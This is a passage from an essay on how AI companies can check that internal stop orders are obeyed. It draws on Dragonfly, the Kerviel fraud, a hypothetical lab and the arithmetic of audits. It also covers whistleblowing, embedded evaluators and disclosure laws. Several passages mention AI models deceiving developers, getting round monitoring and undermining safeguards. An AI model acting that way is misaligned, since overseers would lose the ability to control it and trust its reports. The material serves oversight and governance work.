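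These numbers are roughly consistent with people finishing up their work, which is how some sources who knew the project explained the changes. One of them still believed Dragonfly was dead. Since August 2017 the code had received between about 150 and 500 changes a month. December was at the top of that range, but January and February averaged a little over 200 each, less than half December's total. The cost centre is ambiguous too, because accountants may take weeks to catch up with a reorganisation.

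Even so, the employees' suspicion was reasonable. Pichai had refused to rule out a later launch, and Colin McMillen, an engineer who resigned that February, expected Google to try again in a year or two, perhaps under another code name. In a statement quoted by The Intercept, Google said there was "no work being undertaken on such a project" and that team members had moved elsewhere. Taken literally, the statement is hard to reconcile with the changes to the code in February, but Google made it later, and the last tasks may have ended by then.

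Someone would have had to read the changes to tell tidying up from new development, because deleting a feature and adding one both count as a change. Google had also never issued a clear stop order to compare the records against. With a list of permitted closing tasks and a date for shutting the cost centre, the employees could have told the two kinds of work apart.

Google staff normally grade each other's projects in an annual performance review, which lets many people see what a team has been doing. For Dragonfly, executives then set up closed review committees of senior managers who already knew about the project, and kept its documents out of the usual review tools. They may only have wanted to prevent another leak, but they also made it harder for colleagues to check the company's denial.

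### Seventy-four alerts at Société Générale

Dragonfly's critics had few records and no power to demand more. Société Générale, a French bank, had plenty of records and the power to demand others, but one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, still secretly made enormous bets on stock markets. The bank discovered the bets in January 2008, and closing them left it with a loss of €4.9 billion.

Kerviel hid each real bet behind an invented trade in the opposite direction, so that the two appeared to cancel out. Before anyone asked the supposed other party to confirm the invented trade, he deleted it and entered a new one. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the final report by the bank's own inspectors, counts 947 invented trades of this type. By 18 January his real position was €49 billion, while the risk limit for his whole desk was €125 million.

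The inspectors found that the bank's controls had generated 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

Staff had mostly followed their procedures. Typically, someone in a support department would notice a strange trade and ask Kerviel about it, and he would call it an error and correct or cancel it. Once the discrepancy was gone, the person dropped the matter. The procedures didn't require anyone to check his explanation or tell a superior, even when the amounts were huge, so hardly anyone did. The market risk team, which raised 25 of the alerts, attributed them to recurring problems with recording trades in the computer systems.

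Kerviel also varied his invented trades, so the questions came from different departments and few people saw more than one or two of them. His managers might have connected the questions, but some of them heard about anomalies in April and May 2007 and did not react. His direct supervisor had resigned that January, and nobody effectively replaced him for two and a half months. In March, Kerviel approved the earnings of his own main account. The next supervisor had no experience of managing traders and did not look at the tools that would have exposed the fraud.

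The fraud came to light partly because the bank's accountants were using an older copy of the trading data. In early January 2008 a risk check flagged eight invented contracts. Kerviel cancelled them, the alert vanished from the daily report and the risk staff considered the problem solved. But the accountants who calculated how much capital the bank needed were working from data they had received on 8 January, which still included the contracts, and their result was far too high. They did not understand Kerviel's explanations and kept asking. He then named a different trading partner and forged a document to support this. On Saturday 19 January the bank checked with that partner and discovered that the contracts were fictitious.

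A similar telephone call could have ended the fraud many months earlier. The actual call worked because it went to somebody who did not depend on Kerviel for the answer. At Larkfield, an investigator who asks the group of four about a strange job should likewise confirm the answer with the project named on the job.

The bank was investigating itself and had an interest in blaming one devious trader rather than finding that managers knew. Its inspectors still criticised the managers harshly. They also found signs that an assistant in a supposedly independent department had helped Kerviel and had entered almost 15% of the invented trades. They could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation, so they left the courts to decide whether the assistant had helped him. If the inspectors were right, reporting to a separate division was not enough to keep the assistant independent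 while working with the same trader every day.

Outside supervision had done no better. Accountancy Age's *Bank of France governor slams SocGen's controls* reports that Société Générale underwent 17 checks in 2006 and 2007, but the resulting recommendations were general and did not address the products Kerviel used.

### Why most alerts are false

The staff saw the 74 alerts one at a time, among alerts about everybody else, so the alerts looked less damning to them than they do in a single table. After the loss, the inspectors looked for similar frauds elsewhere in the bank and picked out 315 people for closer review, none of whom had used Kerviel's methods.

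Even accurate monitoring software can produce mostly false alerts when unapproved work is rare. Suppose Larkfield runs 10,000 jobs in three months and 10 of them are unapproved. Its software flags 90% of unapproved jobs and wrongly flags 1% of approved ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 unapproved jobs, but also about 100 of the 9,990 approved ones, so only about one alert in twelve is real. Investigators who keep clearing harmless jobs may start to check alerts less carefully.

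Larkfield could run a second check on the 109 flagged jobs, using a different kind of record. If that check is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, it will keep about 8 of the 9 real cases and only one of the 100 false ones. Together, the two checks would miss about two of the original ten real cases. A second check using the same records would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

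Counting alerts by project takes less work and might have caught Kerviel. Suppose the 10,000 jobs are split equally among 100 projects, and all ten unapproved jobs are in one of them. A project with no unapproved jobs will average one false alert, and has only about a 0.3% chance of producing five or more. The project with the unapproved jobs will produce about ten alerts. If Larkfield investigates every project with at least five alerts, it will almost certainly find that project, and will investigate an innocent one in only about one of every three quarters.

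False alarms cluster. A team with unusual but legitimate software may trigger the monitor every day, as the bank's risk staff thought was happening with Kerviel. They may have been right about some of the alerts. But a recurring fault is still worth tracing to its cause, because someone could be using it to hide unapproved work.

### The three lines model

At Société Générale, the supervisor of the desk, the risk staff and the inspectors had different jobs. Many companies, especially in finance, organise such jobs according to the three lines model. Schuett (2023) applies this model to AI in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The first line is the managers who run the work and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk, compliance and security staff, who advise the managers, monitor them and challenge their decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks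 whether the other two are doing their jobs.

At Larkfield, the product team's manager would have to obey the stop order, and staff under the head of safety would keep the list of halted methods and look into alerts. An auditor would ask whether the list was up to date and what had happened to last month's alerts.

The auditor reports to the board because directors work part-time and otherwise learn about the company mostly from the executives they are supposed to oversee. A risk executive tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. At Google, an auditor who reported to the board could have taken the privacy report to the directors after Zunger missed the meeting with Pichai.

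Schuett thinks audit is particularly needed where AI companies have promised to pause if their safeguards are inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough, or to comply only on paper. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether this is happening.

There is little direct evidence that internal audit would work. Studies in other industries associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but Schuett concedes in an earlier version of the paper, *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), that these findings may not carry over to AI companies. In a survey cited there, 86% of 51 experts agreed that AI companies should have an internal audit team, but the survey did not measure whether such teams are effective.

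Audits take up researchers' time and could delay a release by weeks or months. Executives can also find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett suggests hiring some auditors and teaching them about AI, while training some AI governance experts in audit. A company could start with a head of audit and two full-time staff, and expand to between three and five staff over two years. A team of that size could not watch thousands of jobs, so it would have to rely on samples and on testing other people's controls.

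### Designing audit for an AI company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that auditors can examine the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) or the way the company makes decisions. Examining only decision-making is the cheapest and least disruptive option, but it can give false reassurance. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency, had written policies for handling security risks but left known weaknesses unrepaired, and attackers exploited them. An audit of a stop order therefore has to cover both the decision and the systems that are supposed to enforce it.

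Auditors' conclusions depend on what they are allowed to see. Larkfield's auditor could use policies, organisation charts and written procedures to confirm that the order was well drafted and went to the right people. The auditor would also need interviews, incident records, computing logs and sometimes the code itself to find out whether people obeyed it. A company worried about theft may be reluctant to give such broad access, because the auditor could leak the material. Gomez and colleagues suggest secure rooms, monitored sessions and access that expires. If the company still refuses, the auditor should state in the report that the audit offers only limited assurance. Schuett would also have auditors report any refusal to the board.

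The company must also decide whether to use its own auditors or an outside firm. Its own auditors know the systems and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. An outside firm looks more independent but needs access to the company's secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who brings in specialists for particular tasks. They also warn against letting former engineers audit controls that they recently helped to design. At Larkfield, this would bar whoever built the job register from auditing it, at least for a while.

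Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas once a year, which is too slow to check compliance with a stop order. The group of four could have finished its experiment by then. Even a rapid review typically takes six to eight weeks. Larkfield would do better to compare its computing records automatically every day, and to have auditors test those comparisons and investigate any unexplained discrepancies.

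### An audit of Larkfield's stop order

Suppose Larkfield's board asks for an audit a month after the halt. The auditor first checks whether everyone received the halt order by comparing the team leaders' confirmations with the payroll and the list of contractors. Anyone who is on either list but missing from the confirmations may never have received it.

The auditor next checks the jobs. The register lists 400 since the halt, and the auditor has time to examine 60 properly, reading the code and not just the description. If 5% of the jobs break the order and the auditor picks 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are clean is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%, so the chance of including at least one violation is about 95%. The true chance of including one is slightly higher because the auditor never draws the same job twice.

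This assumes that the auditor recognises every violation they read. If one in five violations looks innocent after a careful reading, the chance of finding at least one drops to about 91%.

Sampling is much less likely to catch a small breach. If only four of the 400 jobs break the order, the sample has a 48% chance of including at least one of them, and with a single bad job the chance is 15%. So if all 60 sampled jobs are clean, the auditor can be fairly confident that the order is not being ignored on a large scale, but knows very little about whether there is a small breach. To find one, it would be better to pick jobs deliberately, starting with those run by people who know the method or have opened the old weights.

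Sampling the register cannot reveal a job that nobody registered, so the auditor has to compare the register with records that the researchers do not control. Suppose Larkfield owns 2,000 chips, and its registered jobs account for 1,100,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). The machines' own counters show 1,130,000, which is 30,000 more. Engineers trace 22,000 of these to crashed jobs and maintenance, leaving 8,000 unexplained. That is only 0.7% of the total, but it equals about 11 chips running continuously for the month, which may be enough to refine a small model.

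Electricity readings provide a further check because chips use power when they run. They are useful if somebody has tampered with the counters or left a whole rack of machines out of the inventory. They are better at revealing large hidden projects than small ones, since the power used by 11 chips out of 2,000 would probably be lost among ordinary variations in cooling and workload.

Neither the counters nor the electricity meter would reveal work on machines that Larkfield does not own. To find that work, the auditor has to check invoices from cloud computing companies, contractors' bills and employees' expense claims. A few hundred dollars a week on a company card might be for a harmless convenience or a training run. If researchers pay for the machines themselves or use a friend's, the work will not appear in the company's spending records, and the best hope of detecting it is probably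 a tip from a colleague.

The auditor can also test the controls. Schuett suggests asking an engineer to break a policy to see whether anyone notices. At Larkfield, an engineer could try to register a harmless job that appears to use the halted method. If the system accepts it, the list of halted methods is not working, whatever the sample showed. A few dozen such attempts would also give a rough estimate of what share of real violations the monitoring software catches, which the company could otherwise only guess.

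The auditor then reports the findings to the board, including the 8,000 chip-hours that nobody could explain. The number is small, but Société Générale's staff saw many discrepancies disappear without learning what had caused them, and the board can decide for itself whether another week of searching is worthwhile. Somebody should also check later that the company has fixed whatever the audit found.

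### Whether AI companies have internal auditors

In 2023, Schuett judged from public documents that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta seemed to have internal audit teams, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so Alphabet's auditors could in principle examine it. But internal audit has traditionally focused on finance, so an audit team may not examine dangerous research.

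Anthropic has had a team tasked with demonstrating how the company's own methods for aligning its models could fail. This work resembles an audit, but it tests methods rather than checking whether staff have obeyed an order.

Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that frontier AI companies commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certificates. They found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. So at the end of 2025, none of the three specialist developers was publicly known to have an internal audit function of the kind described here. One of them might have had one without announcing it, or created one since.

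European rules mildly encourage the use of internal audit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires them to make somebody responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or a similar body. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code lists internal auditors among those who should share this responsibility, but only "if available".

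## Staff reports, outside assessors and disclosure laws

An engineer who shares an office with Larkfield's group of four might learn in a week what an auditor would need months to find. Her knowledge does little good if she can report it only to the manager who is hiding the work. Warnings also get lost when every manager is honest. If a warning must go through four managers, each with an 80% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Adding a separate route straight to the board's staff, also 80% reliable, would raise the chance of the warning reaching the top to 88%, provided the two routes fail independently.

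The CIA lost Gordon's memorandum in this way, and OpenAI lost one team's warning signs from late May. A company can add routes for warnings by giving staff someone else to report to and by letting outsiders investigate directly. Lawmakers can also require it to disclose some of what it knows.

### What tips reveal and what they miss

The best figures on how hidden wrongdoing is discovered concern fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories in which people defrauded their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of those tips. Employee tips therefore exposed roughly 24% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit.

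However, frauds exposed by tips had lasted a median of 12 months, compared with seven months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring and six for those caught by surveillance. A banned training run might be over in a few weeks, so a company that relies on tips will often learn of it only after it has ended.

Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a median loss of $100,000 per fraud and took 11 months to discover it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. The channels may explain only part of the difference, since an organisation that sets one up probably has better controls in general.

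These numbers are a rough guide at best to research misconduct. Each examiner described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and the survey included only completed investigations with a likely culprit. It therefore leaves out frauds that nobody discovered. Only 15 of the cases in its table of losses by department came from research and development.

Tips would probably expose a smaller share of hidden research than of fraud. ACFE defines occupational fraud as personal enrichment, but researchers who continue a halted project usually take nothing for themselves, and colleagues may sympathise or have side projects of their own, as many did at Neptune. About a third of the fraud tips came from customers and suppliers, who would rarely see an internal training run.

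The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that somebody will report it. If each person who knows has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, a project known to 20 people has an 88% chance of being reported (1 − 0.9²⁰), and one known to four has a 34% chance. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, these figures drop to 64% and 19%. The arithmetic is the same as for the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps the organisation, because one person acting alone is enough. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because one well-known dismissal can frighten everybody at once.

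### How a working channel runs

When people in ACFE's cases told someone in the organisation instead of using a formal channel, they most often told their direct supervisor (32%). This often works, but at Larkfield the supervisor may be one of the people hiding the project, so staff also need someone outside the unit they can tell.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires employers with at least 50 workers to provide a confidential reporting channel and put an impartial person or department in charge of it. Whoever runs the channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the reporter within three months what the employer has done about it.

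Suppose the Larkfield engineer works on the project whose name the group of four has borrowed, and notices that its computing allowance keeps running out. She reports this through a web form. An internal auditor acknowledges the report and gives her a case number so that she can answer questions anonymously. Before anybody speaks to the group, security staff copy the job records and lock the old weights, because a team that knows of an investigation could delete both.

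If the records suggest that the halted method is running, the auditor should have the job stopped that day. The directive's time limits suit a complaint about past conduct but are far too long for a live experiment. Once the job has stopped, the auditor can read the code, check the group's explanation with the project it charged, and report to the board's committee. The engineer should also hear the result, since someone who hears nothing may assume that nobody looked and not report a concern next time.

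Staff will also notice what happens to the people they report. In ACFE's cases, employers dismissed 75% of the employees who had committed fraud but only 52% of the owners and executives. 12% of owners and executives received no punishment, compared with 2% of employees. Owners are hard to dismiss, which explains some of the gap. But if a vice-president who is reported receives only an informal warning, the next person who sees something similar will probably not report it.

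Protecting staff from reprisal is the hardest part. Anonymity helps less in a small team, because if only six people knew about a project, the four who ran it can guess who reported it. Reprisals can also be subtle, such as a poor performance rating or a move to a dull project. The European directive forbids these too, and if someone who made a report is treated this way, the employer has to prove that it had another reason.

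Larkfield could go further by requiring someone outside the reporter's unit to approve any dismissal, demotion or transfer of that person for two years after a report. It should also protect people who report honestly but turn out to be wrong. Otherwise only employees with proof will come forward, and the proof is usually in records they can't open.

### Three dismissals and a resignation at OpenAI

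In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to his post, reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him he was dismissed over the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

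Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The three researchers also wrote to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

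OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reprints the statement, in which the company referred to a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It also promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It gave no specifics because it generally keeps employment matters private.

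The public evidence does not settle the dispute, and both accounts may be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and an employer can enforce the rule more strictly against a critic. The board's Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers addressed their letter, could read the investigation file without publishing it. That would at least give the remaining staff an assurance from someone other than the managers who made the decision.

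Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals could still discourage other employees, since an engineer who can't tell which conversation with METR crossed the line will probably talk to METR less. California's new whistleblower rules for AI companies offer limited help. They protect reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers above the employee, and certain colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but they don't list outside evaluators. A company could remove much of the doubt by telling staff in writing what they may share with assessors and whom to ask about anything else.

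David Robinson resigned at about the same time, after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In his resignation essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, he argues that the companies' culture is a more fundamental problem than specific rules or laws.

Robinson wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He also thinks that before companies build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

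Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said the core of this criticism was correct, and wrote that practices that worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Mowshowitz agrees about culture, because people determined to get round a rule can usually do so. But he thinks Robinson's remedies would have suited the models of six months earlier and will not be enough for much more capable ones.

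The history of stop orders gives Robinson some support. Neither Gordon at the CIA nor OpenAI's on-call staff in June treated doubt as a reason to stop, and better rules alone might not have changed that. An outsider can't easily check an organisation's culture, but a company can at least survey its staff anonymously each year on whether they know where to report a concern and would feel safe doing so.

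### Assessors inside the company

A staff report still depends on somebody in the company being willing to act on it, and there may be nobody willing if the executives support the project. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

Evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, for example on whether the company monitors every internal use, which an outsider can't learn by testing the model.

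Anthropic began giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access on 15 October, starting with six METR employees. They have company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models.

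Anthropic withholds the architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for other companies and it fears leaks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when they really matter. The six evaluators also work separately from the rest of METR, so that colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see the same information.

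METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic has no veto, but can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

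OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company is offering access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. All four can publish their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them safe. Apollo can publicly describe the conditions it worked under and what it could not assess. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally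 confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

The other three agreements are narrower in different ways, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, an evaluation organisation, will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help to monitor and correct training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

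| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools and staff, with three stated exceptions | No veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models undermine safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, data and monitoring records; authorised staff | Two reports; conversations with staff need confirmation |
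| METR at OpenAI | One very large training run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, test results and safety case documents | No public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Analysis of the models' inner workings | Mainly internal, with some public findings |

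### Whether an assessor would find a hidden project

If Larkfield had invited METR on Anthropic's terms, the assessors could have used internal tools and staff could have talked to them freely. Even if nobody had told the assessors about the group of four, one of them might have seen an odd job in the records, or the engineer next door might have brought it up over lunch. They would have had a reasonable chance of discovering the group, though partly by luck.

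Apollo's terms at OpenAI would make the chance much smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, and that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. An engineer who wanted to report a colleague's secret project would probably not choose that route. An assessor limited to one large training run would also be unlikely to see a small job elsewhere, unless the monitoring records included it.

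This criticism is only partly fair, because OpenAI did not ask any of the four to look for hidden projects. Mowshowitz notes that none of their assignments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Somebody would need that assignment to check a stop order. At Larkfield, an assessor with that job could draw random jobs from the register and read the list of halted methods, and any employee could message the assessor without first telling a manager.

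Critics have focused on how OpenAI's agreements fall short of the employee-like access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody had access to the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mowshowitz says the three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat, but he still thinks all four collaborations are worthwhile.

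OpenAI responds that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to meet employees who are not on the approved list. The company has legitimate secrets, and an evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally reveal one to a rival. But keeping managers out of the first conversation between an employee and an assessor would not increase that risk, because the assessor would still have the same duty of confidentiality.

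The argument became public in early December. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was interpreting the whole assessment as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. If so, Apollo's right to explain its limits will be valuable, because the public will learn which questions remain unanswered.

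Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. CNA notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their assessors, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory because they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

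Krell is probably right that six people cannot review everything, and even 17 outside checks at Société Générale missed Kerviel's trades. But six people with broad access may deter a unit from hiding work, because the unit cannot predict where they will look. This deterrent disappears if the unit knows that the assessors are allowed to examine only a particular training run.

### What the law requires

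Outside assessors take part because companies invite them. Laws on advanced AI impose duties that companies cannot cancel, but most of these duties apply only to the largest developers and models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The law requires a developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight. It must also describe the internal governance that puts the framework into practice. The developer must send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

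New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its requirements for frameworks broadly resemble California's. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

| Subject | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Risk assessments, with regular summaries to the state | Broadly similar to California | Each model report describes the model's use, including in developing other models |
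| Responsibility | Published account of internal governance | Broadly similar to California | Named roles for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on reprisals; anonymous channel at large developers | Left mainly to general labour law | No reprisals for reports to authorities; yearly reminder of the policy |

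The definition of an incident matters more than the time limits. In California, theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if the model does it to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Larkfield would probably not have to report the false account that made its lead team halt the method.

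Under California's rules for anonymous reporting channels, the developer must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. However, the law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but the engineer who noticed the missing computing time might not. She may have to rely on the state's older law, which protects employees who report suspected legal violations.

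### What reaches a small side project

If the group of four at Larkfield trains a small model from scratch, the model falls far below California's limit of 10²⁶ operations, and the duties on frontier models do not apply. If the group refines a copy of a frontier model, the computing from the original training also counts towards the limit. The refined copy is then legally a frontier model, even if the group used only a few chips for a weekend, and Larkfield's duty to manage the risks of internal use would cover it. But Larkfield can assess only the projects it knows about, so somebody would have to find the group's work before that duty could have any effect.

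Breaking a stop order is not in itself illegal. A large developer could change this by stating in its published framework that stop orders bind every unit at any scale. Because California requires such a developer to follow its own framework, ignoring an order could then violate the law and carry a penalty of up to $1 million. An employee who reported it would also have a better claim to protection. Companies may hesitate to turn an internal rule into a legal liability, but the risk is smaller for a company that intends to enforce its stop orders.

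Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what developers should disclose about internal use. Their April paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposes a list of questions in four categories.

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal inference they use |
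| Usage | What tasks they do; how long they work without human direction; how much of their work on training systems an expert reviews |
| Safeguards | What monitoring exists; whether staff have tried to make a model fool it |
| Governance | Which uses the company prohibits; who has access; how staff report incidents |

Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by the work it does, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems. Their definition includes models that are also sold to the public, and it sets no minimum size, so a small model could qualify. If Larkfield's group of four used its agent to write training examples for the next flagship, the company would have to describe this use in its disclosures. If the group only trained the agent to test a theory about what went wrong, it is less clear that the definition would apply.

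Developers worry that such disclosures would show rivals how they work, or help attackers and misaligned models avoid safeguards. News that one company had moved much of its computing to internal research might also push its competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. To limit the work involved, a developer could report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

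Some evidence suggests that showing outsiders the details helps. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses. However, he was testing safeguards that Anthropic knew it had, and a project hidden from managers would not appear in any list they made for an evaluator.

The proposed questions also do not cover halted work. A regulator could add two, asking which methods the company has stopped for safety reasons and what it has done to check that nobody is still using them. Larkfield's managers might answer the second honestly and still be wrong. But to answer it, they would have to compare their computing records with the list of halted methods, which might expose the group's use of a borrowed project name.
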